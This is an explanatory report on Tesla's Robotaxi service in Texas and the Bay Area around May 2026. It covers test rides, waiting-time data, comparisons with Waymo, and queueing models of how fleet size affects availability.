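# Tesla's Robotaxi service in May 2026: waits, fleet size, crashes under remote driving and the promise of expansion

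## What Tesla's Robotaxi service was in spring 2026

Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that the American carmaker Tesla runs with cars meant to drive themselves. In May 2026 it had a few dozen cars covering parts of three Texas cities (Austin, Dallas and Houston). Some cars carried a Tesla employee who watched the system and could intervene, and others carried only passengers. People in the San Francisco Bay Area could book a ride through the same app, but a person drove the car. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, gave a fleet of more than 1,300 vehicles at the start of December 2026, most of them in Texas and Florida, based on Robotaxi Tracker, a website that counts the cars from crowd-sourced and public data.

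### How a ride works

Tesla's *Robotaxi*, a help page for riders, explains how to take a ride using a phone app. The rider types in a destination, looks at the fare and the expected wait, and confirms. When the car arrives, the rider checks its licence plate against the app, gets in, buckles up and taps "Start Ride". Tesla may cancel the ride if the rider has not turned up after seven minutes.

The destination has to be inside the service area, the mapped zone (also called a geofence) where the cars accept and complete rides. In April 2026, the zone covered 244 square miles in Austin, but only about 24 in Houston's northwestern suburbs and about the same in Dallas, including downtown, according to Robotaxi Tracker figures in Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch*. In Austin, Tesla kept its driverless cars, those with no employee on board, to a limited part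 of the zone until early June, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

The car was a Model Y, Tesla's electric SUV, which navigated by camera and had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that relying on cameras alone lets the company put taxis on the road quickly (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). Waymo, its main rival, also uses lidar and radar, which is more expensive. Musk also expected to enlarge the fleet by adding ordinary owners' Teslas through a software update.

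Tesla says it designed the system for a broad range of conditions. Its *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and fire crews, lists freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking garages, by day and by night, in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes floods, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane winds. The service area, where Tesla chose to offer rides, covered only a small part of the places that meet these conditions.

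If something goes wrong, the rider can tap "Support" on the car's touchscreen or in the app and speak to a Tesla representative. A "Pull Over" button stops the car at the nearest safe place, and a representative then contacts the rider. According to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, after a collision the car should stop in its lane, switch on the hazard lights and open a voice line to the company. If nobody on board answers, staff call emergency services.

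Tesla's remote operators helped with the car as well as the rider. The company described their work in a letter of 26 March 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned several robotaxi companies about such staff and whose office has published the replies. Tesla had operators in Austin and in Palo Alto, California. By its account, they watched a queue of requests for help, and internal software connected them to a vehicle only when it assigned them a case. An operator could then advise the driving system, change the car's path or destination, unlock the doors or reboot the system. Advice of this kind is usually called remote assistance, because the software keeps driving. Tesla also allowed remote driving, in which a person elsewhere controls steering and speed directly, but only at low speed and as a last resort.

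### Automated driving and driver assistance

The industry classifies driving software by levels set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, driver assistance, the software steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. An automated driving system, or ADS, does the whole driving task within set conditions without human supervision. At Level 4, the system must also be able to stop safely if something fails or it leaves those conditions, without needing anyone in the car to take over.

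Level 2 and Level 4 differ in what the human is required to do. A car that drives for an hour without the driver touching anything is still Level 2 if the driver had to be ready to take over throughout. A Level 4 car with an employee aboard as a precaution is still Level 4, as long as its design does not depend on that employee.

Tesla ran both kinds under one brand. It called the Austin system a Level 4 ADS in its manual for first responders and, as an operator of automated vehicles, reported the Texas cars' crashes to the federal road safety regulator. In the Bay Area, where the rides began in July 2025, its drivers used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system Tesla sells to car owners. That name misleads many people, and Tesla warns in a footnote to it in the *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, that the product needs active driver supervision and "does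 not make the vehicle autonomous".

Tesla ran the Bay Area service on a California charter-party carrier (TCP) permit, which covers carrying paying passengers in chauffeured vehicles. Casey Blaine, a senior regulatory lawyer at Tesla, told the California Public Utilities Commission in a November 2025 email that the software there was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Insurance Journal reported that Bloomberg News obtained the email through a public records request. Tesla told customers the same thing less prominently, in App Store text that called the Bay Area rides "non-autonomous" and is reproduced in Appfelstrudel's *Tesla Robotaxi*. Tesla would have needed further permits to carry passengers there with nobody at the wheel. Claims Journal (2026) noted that as of January 2026 Tesla had not applied for one even to test without safety drivers,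 and state officials told Bloomberg in June that it had still taken no steps toward a driverless service.

Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, thinks the shared app exposes an inconsistency in Tesla's claims. He told Bloomberg that "Tesla is telling two diametrically opposed fictions about that reality." He has a point, because Musk had described the Austin software as an improved version of Full Self-Driving, so Tesla was telling one state that its software needed a human and another that a close relative of it did not. The two claims don't necessarily contradict each other, since a version tuned and tested for one city may be fit for duties that the general product is not. But the maker assigns a system's SAE level, which describes what the system was designed to do, so the level is not evidence of how well the Texas cars drove.

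### Who was on board

Headlines in 2025 and 2026 used the word "robotaxi" for three different arrangements.

| On board besides the passengers | Who did the driving | Where, in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driver at the wheel | The driver, helped by Level 2 software | San Francisco Bay Area |
| A safety monitor, there to watch and intervene | The automated driving system | Some cars in Austin |
| Nobody | The automated driving system, with remote staff on call | Other cars in Austin; Dallas and Houston, by Tesla's account |

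Only the last of these is driverless in the ordinary sense, and Tesla calls it "unsupervised". Tesla's report for the first quarter of 2026 listed all three Texas cities as "Ramping Unsupervised". In Austin, this meant a mixed fleet. Some cars carried an employee and others had no one in the front seats, and a rider could get one of each in the same afternoon.

The service reached this state in steps:

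- 22 June 2025: Tesla opened the service in Austin with 10 or 12 cars, a hand-picked group of riders and a flat fare of $4.20. An employee sat in the front passenger seat.
- July 2025: Bay Area rides began, with drivers.
- 1 September 2025: Tesla added highways to the Austin service. On trips that used them, the monitor sat in the driver's seat.
- 22 January 2026: the first public rides without a monitor took place in Austin.
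- 18 April 2026: Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston, and described the rides in both cities as unsupervised.

In Austin, Tesla's monitors normally sat in the passenger seat from the launch through May 2026, but from September 2025 they took the driver's seat for highway trips. Whether Tesla still kept to the highway rule by spring 2026 is unclear. Reports disagree about the seating, mostly because of the September change. Burnett, in *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver’s seat*, described a general move behind the wheel and noted that it coincided with a Texas law that tightened oversight of such vehicles. Tesla said that monitors took the driver's seat "only" for trips with highway driving, as a cautious first step, according to ArenaEV (2025). Later reports fit Tesla's version better. Molla, in *Tesla Robotaxi waitlist now open to all*, still placed the Austin monitor in the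 passenger seat that September. TechSpot did the same in spring 2026 for most of the cars, as did Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), published on 12 May, for the cars that still had a monitor. Axios reported in April that safety drivers were "behind the wheel" in most Austin cars, but that was probably loose wording.

When Tesla began carrying passengers without a monitor on board on 22 January, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the company was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet", as the motoring site InsideEVs reported. One enthusiast, David Moss, said he went through 58 robotaxis before he got one without a monitor. A rider's video showed Tesla staff following in a chase car, which The Drive (2026) took to mean that the monitors had moved to another vehicle. The passengers did ride with nobody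 in charge on board, but in the first days there were few such cars and they were closely supervised from outside. By mid-April only about a dozen of the Austin cars were fully driverless.

### Waymo

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the obvious comparison because it offered driverless rides in all three of Tesla's Texas cities and had a long head start. It launched its ride service in the Phoenix area in December 2018 with safety drivers at the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020.

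Waymo prepares a city for much longer than Tesla does before it admits riders. Reuters reports that Waymo maps a market in high definition and tests extensively before entering it. Musk has criticised this approach and claims that Tesla's technology "works anywhere". Waymo (2023) explained that it begins with a small test fleet, closed to the public and driven at first by human specialists. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the later steps. Engineers compare the software's driving in the new city with a proven baseline, adjust the software where local streets or habits cause trouble, and check the changes on the road and in simulation. The cars then run with nobody at the wheel before the company admits passengers.

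The time this takes varies by city. In November 2025 Waymo announced that it would begin driverless operations in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks, and it opened all four to riders the following February. Denver has taken far longer: the Colorado Sun (2026) reported in August 2026 that Waymo had been testing there and recording the streets in 3D since the previous September, and still had no exact public opening date. The description of the method comes from Waymo, which has every reason to make it sound thorough, but the Denver dates at least show that the company was willing to wait.

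In practice Tesla's approach was closer to Waymo's than Musk's phrase suggests. Tesla also confined its cars to mapped zones, and in April 2026 it listed preparations, including testing and permits, as under way in Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. The two companies' Houston zones were about the same size, but Waymo's 23 square miles included downtown, while Tesla's zone was nearly 14 miles from downtown.

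Waymo's service was much larger than Tesla's. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 paid rides a week across ten markets in March 2026. The best figure from May for Waymo's fleet size comes from a safety recall, which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles. That is every Waymo vehicle capable of running driverless with the software in question, so it may include some that were not carrying passengers at the time.

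## Reporters' test rides in Dallas, Houston and Austin

In spring 2026, reporters from Reuters and Bloomberg News booked rides with Tesla's service through the app. Reuters published its account on 12 May, less than four weeks after Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston, and Bloomberg published its account of rides in Austin on 10 June. Both found that cars were often hard to get and tended to stop some way from the passenger's destination. Neither described a crash on a test ride.

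### Dallas and Houston

One Monday afternoon, a Reuters reporter set out from Southern Methodist University for Dallas City Hall, about five miles south along a major freeway. He first requested a Robotaxi at 4:55 p.m. At about the same time, Uber showed an 8-minute wait for a 22-minute ride.

| Stage | Robotaxi | Uber's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a car | 36 minutes | – |
| Waiting for it to arrive | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
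| Riding | Nearly 35 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Walking to City Hall | 15 minutes | – |
| Total | About 105 minutes | 30 minutes |

While the reporter was trying to get a car, the app showed either "high service demand" or "no rides available nearby". His trip took 75 minutes longer than Uber's estimate. Getting a car accounted for 47 of those minutes, the slower ride added 13, and the walk from the drop-off to his destination added 15. He didn't take the Uber, which might have taken longer than estimated, but even if the estimate was ten minutes too low, the robotaxi was more than an hour slower.

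The ride was slow because the car stayed off North Central Expressway, the main road into downtown, and used surface streets. It then stopped at a parking lot. When the reporter pressed the support button, an agent told him that the area around his destination was "restricted" and said, "We're still in the beta version." That area was inside the service area on the map that Tesla had posted on social media the month before.

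The reporter also booked rides to two other places downtown. Each time, the app showed beforehand that the drop-off point was about 15 minutes' walk from the destination. On the trip to a farmers' market, the car left him on the far side of a freeway, and the suggested walking route went beneath overpasses that were full of trash and smelled of urine.

On another ride the car failed four times to make the same left turn. The car had to turn right by a freeway exit ramp, where signs forbade entry, and this unusual layout seemed to cause the problem. Each time, the car went straight and then made right turns around the block to try again. The reporter explained the problem to a remote attendant, and soon afterwards the car turned left. Reuters did not establish what the attendant had done. Tesla said its operators could change a car's path, so the attendant probably helped, but the car may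 have made the turn on its own on the fifth attempt.

In Houston a second reporter tried the service on a weeknight and got one ride. When she asked for another, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and later cancelled the booking. She searched for another half hour, found nothing and took an Uber.

### Austin

Reuters described no individual rides in Austin, where its reporter spent three weeks checking waiting times in the app. The best account of rides there is Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026), which Insurance Journal reprinted. A Bloomberg reporter used the service on and off for several weeks and often waited up to 30 minutes. At times the app rejected bookings with a message about high demand. Three of ten rides had a safety monitor in the front seat. Tesla phased out the monitors over the following months, and The Next Web's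 *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reported the end of the phase-out in September.

One driverless car arrived at a Tesla showroom but did not start the trip. Its screen showed red bars and the message "Please contact support for assistance." A remote assistant advised the reporter to book another car, which was 13 minutes away.

Other cars stopped across the street or several buildings away even though parking was available right outside. One ride to a coffee shop ended in an alley, where the car briefly blocked a truck. When the reporter hailed the same car from the coffee shop a little later, it parked on a different street, out of sight.

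### What the faults point to

Only some of these complaints concern the driving software.

| Fault | Examples | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No car | Long search in Dallas, no second ride in Houston, refused bookings in Austin | Too few cars |
| Slow route | Surface streets instead of the expressway in Dallas | Operating rule |
| Drop-off a long walk away | City Hall and the farmers' market in Dallas | Operating rule |
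| Stop nearby but in the wrong place | The alley and the side street in Austin | Software or map data |
| Driving decision | The left turn in Dallas | Software |
| Trip that would not start | The showroom in Austin | Software or hardware |
| Support without a remedy | City Hall and the showroom | Operating rules, or limits on what staff could do |

The shortage of cars is the easiest problem to explain. Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026) cited Robotaxi Tracker's figures for 3 May, which were five driverless cars in Dallas and six in Houston. These are cumulative totals of cars the site had verified, so fewer may have been on the road at any one moment. With five cars, a handful of simultaneous customers is enough to produce "high service demand". A taxi firm with five excellent human drivers would have had the same trouble,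 so the lack of available cars is weak evidence about how well the software drove.

The slow route in Dallas was probably Tesla's choice. The car avoided the obvious freeway, although Tesla's manual for first responders lists freeways among the roads the system can handle. The limit was still in place in Austin in September, when *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a rider whose short trip took more than an hour because the car could not use highways.

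A rule of this kind may reflect doubts about the software, at least at high speed. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* (2026) applies this view to everything in the Reuters account, treating both long waits and slow routes as symptoms of a safety system that Tesla could not scale up. This is persuasive for the routes, because a company confident in its cars at 70 mph would have little reason to send them through 35 minutes of city streets. The shortage of cars could also have had other causes.

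Bad drop-offs had at least two causes. In Dallas, the support agent blamed a restricted area. Nobody mentioned restrictions to the Bloomberg reporter in Austin, and the available parking outside suggests that the cars chose their stopping places badly or worked from poor map data. Having a monitor on board did not always prevent bad drop-offs. An Austin rider quoted by Bloomberg had a monitor in the car, but it still stopped a quarter of a mile short. As the rider walked the rest of the way, a Waymo was letting out a passenger at the right spot, so the street was evidently not the obstacle.

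The left turn was the clearest driving error on the reporters' rides, but it was fairly harmless, since the car just went around the block. The support agents' main weakness was that they could often explain a problem but not fix it. The City Hall agent could not bring the passenger any closer, and the showroom agent could not get the car moving.

### Riders' own accounts

Chris Ramos, a Dallas resident, had a worse trip on the opening weekend in April than any the reporters described. He posted videos of it on X as TexasTSLA and spoke to Business Insider, and Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) draws on the videos and the interview. Ramos waited almost two hours for a car. It mostly handled city driving smoothly, but did not turn right at a red light where he thought the turn was allowed, while a driver behind honked.

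The car then missed an exit and ended up on a highway with traffic moving at 80 to 90 mph. It sped up to match, then slowed down to look for somewhere to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped seconds later. This was more serious than a missed turn, because slowing down in fast traffic can cause a crash. The car behaved as if it wasn't supposed to be there, which fits the idea that Tesla was keeping its driverless cars off highways, though the videos can't prove that.

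Later the car tried to drop Ramos off 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times before support staff took over. At one point, while the car was moving at 40 mph, the touchscreen froze on an instruction to exit safely. The ride of about 11 miles took 54 minutes and cost around $18. Ramos, a Tesla fan, said he would not recommend the service to his grandmother.

Ramos kept riding. In August, *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* (Lambert, 2026) followed up on his case and covered complaints from other Tesla enthusiasts. Ramos said the car "panicked" and missed the drop-off on one ride that month. On another, it kept passing his group's destination until they gave up and walked. After filming a car stuck in the middle of a road on 21 August, he wrote, "I'm done taking these rides," according to Electrek.

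Other riders were happy with their trips. *Field Report*, from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, covers a driverless ride in Austin in March. Tesla had only a few such cars then, and the newsletter's team needed several tries to get one. They called the experience "unremarkable", which they meant as praise, and thought the car drove more smoothly than a person would have on the same route. They also reported that no chase car followed them. Their main complaints were that driverless cars covered only a small part of the service area and that the team had to take an Uber to Tesla's factory outside it.

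Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi in Texas* (2026) quotes a similar verdict from July by a prolific Tesla enthusiast who posts as Whole Mars Catalog. The enthusiast praised the private cabin, the sound system and the games, and reported no driving mistakes, but said that the car was too cautious, braked unnecessarily and sometimes took longer routes to avoid freeways, and that often no car was available.

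None of these witnesses is neutral. The newsletter's publisher had a bullish rating on Tesla, and Basenor sells accessories to Tesla owners. Their complaints are more useful than their praise, because enthusiasts had no motive to invent a shortage of cars or a habit of avoiding freeways, and they reported the same two problems as Reuters. EVwire, which covered the launch in Dallas and Houston, also noted waits of more than 20 minutes just to be able to book. The accounts differ on the driving itself, but the enthusiasts may well have described their own trips correctly, since a short ride on ordinary streets can easily miss the kind of intersection the car could not handle in Dallas.

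### How much the test rides can show

Reuters described three or four rides in Dallas and one in Houston, and Bloomberg described ten in Austin. That is enough to find common problems. In Dallas, the drop-offs were about a 15-minute walk from all three downtown destinations. This pattern is too consistent to be bad luck, but the destinations were close together, and rides elsewhere in the city might have gone better.

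So few rides are almost useless for judging safety. If a service had a crash on every sixth ride, a tester would still have about a 6% chance of taking 15 rides without one. Any robotaxi service that a city would tolerate has a crash rate thousands of times lower, far too low for a few reporters to detect. Neither the absence of crashes on these rides nor the missed left turn is therefore evidence of how safe the cars were.

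The results also depend on when and where the reporters rode. The Dallas trip began just before five on a weekday, when demand for taxis is usually high, and ended downtown, where Tesla had restricted drop-offs. A rider travelling between residential streets on a Sunday morning might have had a much better ride. Neither news organisation explained how it chose its trips, and reporters tend to write more about trips that go wrong.

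Tesla had the logs and could have cleared up some of this, but it did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment or to Bloomberg's question about whether all the Austin cars now ran without monitors. So there is no public explanation of why part of downtown Dallas was off limits or how typical the failed bookings were.

### The Austin police

The most favourable statement from someone outside Tesla came from William White, the police lieutenant who oversees autonomous-vehicle safety for the city of Austin. He told Reuters that Tesla had had no major crashes or traffic citations there and had generally been responsive to the city's questions. City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists him among the officials who briefed council members on driverless cars and emergency crews. He also criticised driverless cars from all companies, saying in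 remarks quoted by the Austin Chronicle that they had trouble with human traffic control and obeyed traffic signals more reliably than they obeyed officers.

A clean citation record is weaker evidence of safe driving than it sounds, because Austin's police rarely ticket driverless cars for how they drive. Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) found only six such citations across all companies. An officer can ticket a human driver in a few minutes, but ticketing a driverless car requires submitting a sworn affidavit describing the violation to the municipal court, which then has to find and summon the right person at the company. White called the process "more time-consuming and cumbersome".

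Parking tickets are much simpler, since an officer just leaves one on the windshield. Between November 2024 and the end of May 2026, Austin gave driverless-car companies 21 parking tickets, 20 to Waymo and one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Tesla got none, but it had only about 50 cars in Austin when Waymo had more than 250. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have received about four tickets over the full period, and fewer given that it started more than six months in.

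On 8 June Cathie Wood, the head of the investment firm ARK Invest, released a video of a driverless Tesla ride in Austin and mentioned that the car had got a $75 ticket. The ticket was for parking, according to her post, which is reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxi gets a $75 parking ticket*. Tesla Oracle guessed that the car had waited too long at the pickup point. Wood praised the ride as smooth, and she had reason to want it to be, because ARK's valuation of Tesla treats robotaxis as the main source of the company's value (Ashraf, 2026, *TSLA Stock*).

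White's one complaint about the driving was speed. On test rides in 2025 he consistently saw the cars go 5 mph over the posted limit. Tesla told him that it was safer to keep up with the flow of traffic. "At no time would we ever advocate that you program your vehicles to speed," he replied. Tesla's argument has some basis, since traffic engineers do worry about cars that move much slower than those around them, but it means that the speeding was deliberate, not a software fault. Passengers would hardly have noticed it. None of the reporters mentioned speeding, and Whole Mars Catalog complained in July that the car didn't go fast enough.

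## Waiting times in Austin, evening service and the effect of a small fleet

The test rides showed that a Tesla robotaxi could be hard to get, but not how often. Austin has better data, because a Reuters reporter checked the waiting time there eight times a day, from morning through evening, for three weeks in April 2026. Reuters reported that the wait was over 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks, and that no car was available 27% of the time.

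Waymo's customers in Austin, who book through Uber, waited three to six minutes on average, or 10 to 15 at busy times, according to Austin American-Statesman figures cited in Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026). Reporters who ordered Tesla's cars waited 29 and 13 minutes.

### How precise the April figures are

If the reporter missed none, eight checks a day for 21 days make 168 checks, so 27% is about 45 checks without a car. If the checks were independent, the standard error would be √(0.27 × 0.73 / 168), or 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% range, about two standard errors each way, would be roughly 20 to 34%.

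But the checks were not independent. They were probably about two hours apart, and whatever caused a shortage at 4 p.m. could easily last until 6. A car in the workshop, for example, is missing all day. In February, Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' status check* reported that Tesla stopped the Austin service when it rained, so a single wet day could also account for several of the 45 failures. If results from the same day had a fairly mild correlation of 0.2, the 168 checks would provide about as much information as 70 independent ones, and the range for the failure rate would widen to roughly 17 to 37%.

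A bigger problem is that Reuters did not explain how it counted the checks that found no car. It may have included them in the "long waits" or counted them separately, and the choice greatly changes the estimate of a rider's chance of getting a car within 15 minutes.

| How Reuters may have counted | Car within 15 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes | No car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No car" counts as a long wait | 50% | 23% | 27% |
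| "No car" is separate, and all shares are of all checks | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Shares for waits cover only the checks that found a car | About 36% | About 36% | 27% |

The first reading is the least likely. If "no car" counted as a wait of 25 minutes or more, those checks alone would make up the "more than one-quarter", and reporting both figures would have had little point. Reuters gave the 25-minute figure as a share of "checks", which fits the second reading best. On that reading, more than half of all checks found either no car or one at least 25 minutes away.

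Reuters also did not give the pickup points. In a service area of 244 square miles, waits downtown and on the northern edge could have been very different at the same moment. It is unclear how many of the offered cars were driverless. Most Tesla cars in Austin still had a safety monitor in April, so the figures can't be used to judge the driverless part of the service alone.

Finally, the reporter recorded what the app offered, which is not always what a rider gets, as the cancelled booking in Houston showed.

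### Robotaxi Tracker's automatic checks

Robotaxi Tracker also measured waits. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, told Futurism in *Small Time* that he found Tesla's app would give an estimated arrival time before a booking, and that he set up a server to request an estimate every five minutes at about ten points in each service area. The site counts the service as available only if the app returns a number of minutes, so "high demand" messages and errors both count as unavailable, according to its *Methodology*.

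This method has clear advantages over a reporter with a phone because it checks fixed points thousands of times a day, at all hours. According to the tracker's data in Electrek's status check, the Austin service was available only 19% of the time over 48 hours in February 2026, whereas Reuters found a car on 73% of its checks in April.

Both figures could be right. The tracker's figure included the small hours and pickup points all over the zone, and two days is a very short period for a service that rain could stop. Availability also varied a lot by week. The summaries listed with Robotaxi Tracker's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Apr 10, 2026)* (2026) describe Austin as the most constrained of the compared markets in one week of early 2026, sharply better in another, and improving again by 10 April, so Reuters may have sampled a relatively good month.

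### Driverless rides in the evening

On 4 May 2026 Tesla extended its driverless rides in Austin into the evening. They had previously ended in mid-afternoon. Robotaxi Tracker reported the change in a post on X, which Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment* (2026) reproduced. Neither the post nor the article gave a new closing time.

Before May 2026, Tesla already offered night rides in Austin, but with an employee in the car. Teslarati reported that Tesla moved its closing time from midnight to 2 a.m. about two and a half months after the launch, with service starting at 6 a.m. According to Robotaxi Tracker, the service has run around the clock since 11 December 2025. From May, an evening rider might get a car with nobody in the front seats.

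Tesla's cars navigate by camera, so darkness is harder for them than for most of their rivals. At night a camera has to collect light for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplify a weak signal, which makes the picture grainy. Worn lane markings and pedestrians in dark clothes stand out less, and oncoming headlights can wash out part of the image. The right exposure also keeps changing as the car passes between street lamps and unlit stretches. Lidar has less trouble because it emits its own light.

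Even if the software could not yet handle the dark, that can't be the whole reason Tesla used to end service in mid-afternoon. The sun sets in Austin at about 6 p.m. in late January, when driverless rides began, and after 8 p.m. in early May, so the old cutoff always left hours of daylight unused. Tesla may also have wanted to avoid rush-hour traffic, or to run the cars only while enough engineers and support staff were at work.

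Dallas and Houston had driverless rides in the evening, including after dark, from their opening in April. Austin got them more than two weeks later, although Tesla had the most experience there. One likely explanation is that Austin had monitored cars to cover the evenings. By Tesla's account the other two cities had none, so an afternoon cutoff for driverless rides would have left them with no evening service.

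The start of evening service shows that Tesla was confident enough to try it, but it would take months of driving to show whether that confidence was justified. Teslarati, which covers Tesla favourably, wrote that reliable running after sunset "validates the robustness" of Tesla's software, a claim that was premature on the first day.

### Driverless rides across the Austin area

A month later, at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 3 June, Tesla more than doubled the area its driverless cars serve in Austin, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026). "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area," the company posted on X, as quoted in Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

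Driverless cars started in a very small area, and in February they kept to a corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street, Electrek reported. Tesla enlarged the area slightly at the end of March, when Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised 'Robotaxi' area in Austin* (2026) estimated that only four to eight cars were running without a monitor. Just before the June change, the area was still a small part of South Austin.

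Tesla probably opened all of its existing Austin service area to driverless cars without expanding it. Ashok Elluswamy wrote that driverless cars were now available in the entire Austin geofence, according to the Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal. Monitored cars already served that zone. Electrek's *Tesla expands 'Robotaxi' to entire Austin metro* (2026) put the area at "potentially thousands of square miles", which would be right if Tesla had meant the official five-county metropolitan area, but it almost certainly didn't.

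The newly opened areas included the suburbs of Pflugerville and Manor, the airport and Tesla's factory, according to a Teslarati list quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026).

Teslarati and Tesla North also mentioned Interstate 35, the main highway through the city. Lambert found the restriction on highway driving still in place in September, so the cars do not seem to have driven on I-35 for long, if at all, though they may have been able to serve addresses on both sides of it. The restriction makes the larger zone less useful than it looks on a map, because avoiding highways adds the most time on trips to the airport and the outer suburbs.

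The extension did not immediately make the whole service driverless. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the entire Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervision.

CleanTechnica expected waits to get longer, because Tesla had enlarged the zone without adding cars. Robotaxi Tracker showed 20 driverless cars in Austin that day, down from 27 in mid-May.

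### Distance to the nearest free car

Part of any wait is the drive to the passenger. Imagine n idle cars at random places in an area of A square miles. A circle of radius r around the rider covers πr² square miles, and the chance that it contains no idle car is about e^(−πr²n/A). Adding up this chance over all distances r (an integral, in mathematical terms) gives the mean distance to the nearest idle car:

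d = ½ × √(A / n)

Researchers call this the square root law. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) derives it in this way and uses it to estimate pickup times. The economist Richard Arnott found the same relationship in 1996, according to *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems* (2021).

The formula works well even for a handful of cars in a small zone, although its derivation assumes many cars and no boundary. With a single idle car in a square zone, the exact average distance is about 0.52 × √A instead of 0.5 × √A. *Identifying Critical Fleet Sizes Using a Novel Agent-Based Modelling Framework* (2020), a study of driverless fleets, uses the higher factor throughout. A company can cut the average distance by about a quarter if it parks its idle cars evenly around the zone instead of at random.

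In a zone of 30 square miles, a little larger than Tesla's zones in Dallas and Houston, the nearest car is on average 1.6 miles away in a straight line if three cars are idle, and 2.7 miles away if only one is. Assuming that the route by road is 1.3 times as long and that the car averages 15 mph including stops, it takes about 8 minutes to reach the rider with three idle cars and 14 minutes with one. The assumed speed may be too high, since Chris Ramos's ride in Dallas averaged only 12 mph.

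The first few idle cars shorten the drive to the rider the most. Going from one idle car to four halves that drive, and halving it again takes sixteen cars.

### The chance that every car is busy

The square root law applies only when at least one car is free, so estimating waits also requires knowing how often none is. Telephone engineers faced the same question a century ago, when they had to decide how many lines an exchange needed so that callers would rarely find them all in use. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang answered it with the Erlang loss formula, or Erlang B. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) applies the formula to spare drones, and *Control of Robotic Mobility-On-Demand Systems* (2014) uses a similar loss model for robotic taxis in Manhattan.

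Two numbers go into the formula. One is the number of cars, N. The other is the load, a, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours a car needs for each job. The share of requests that find every car busy is:

B = (aᴺ / N!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ/N!)

Tesla does not publish demand figures, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose that three cars are on duty, that three requests come in per hour at random times, and that each job takes 45 minutes, counting the drive to the rider, the boarding and the trip. The load is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so an average of 2.25 cars would be busy if every request were served. The formula gives 1.90 ÷ 7.68, so about 25% of requests would come when all three cars are busy, because requests bunch together. There may be none for half an hour and then four within ten minutes.

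The same calculation also gives the chance that one, two or all three cars are free, so the two formulas can be combined.

| Free cars when a request arrives | How often | Drive to the rider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 29% | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 33% | 14 minutes |
| 0 | 25% | No car |

Riders who get a car wait about 12 minutes on average. Someone who needs a ride each way has about a 56% chance of getting both, if the two attempts are independent. The Houston reporter had roughly this experience, getting one ride but not a second.

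The model's 25% is close to the 27% that Reuters found in Austin only by coincidence, because the Austin service had more cars and a far larger zone, and the model's result depends heavily on the assumed demand. In the model, 13% of riders get no car at two requests an hour, and 35% get none at four. The model does show that a shortage of cars is enough to cause failures on this scale.

Erlang's formula also assumes that people who find no car give up. The Manhattan study pointed out that in reality passengers would wait in line for the next vehicle. Tesla's service was somewhere in between, because the app often refused bookings outright, as the formula assumes, but riders kept trying, as the Reuters reporter in Dallas did. Retries add to the load, so the true share of failed attempts would be higher than 25%.

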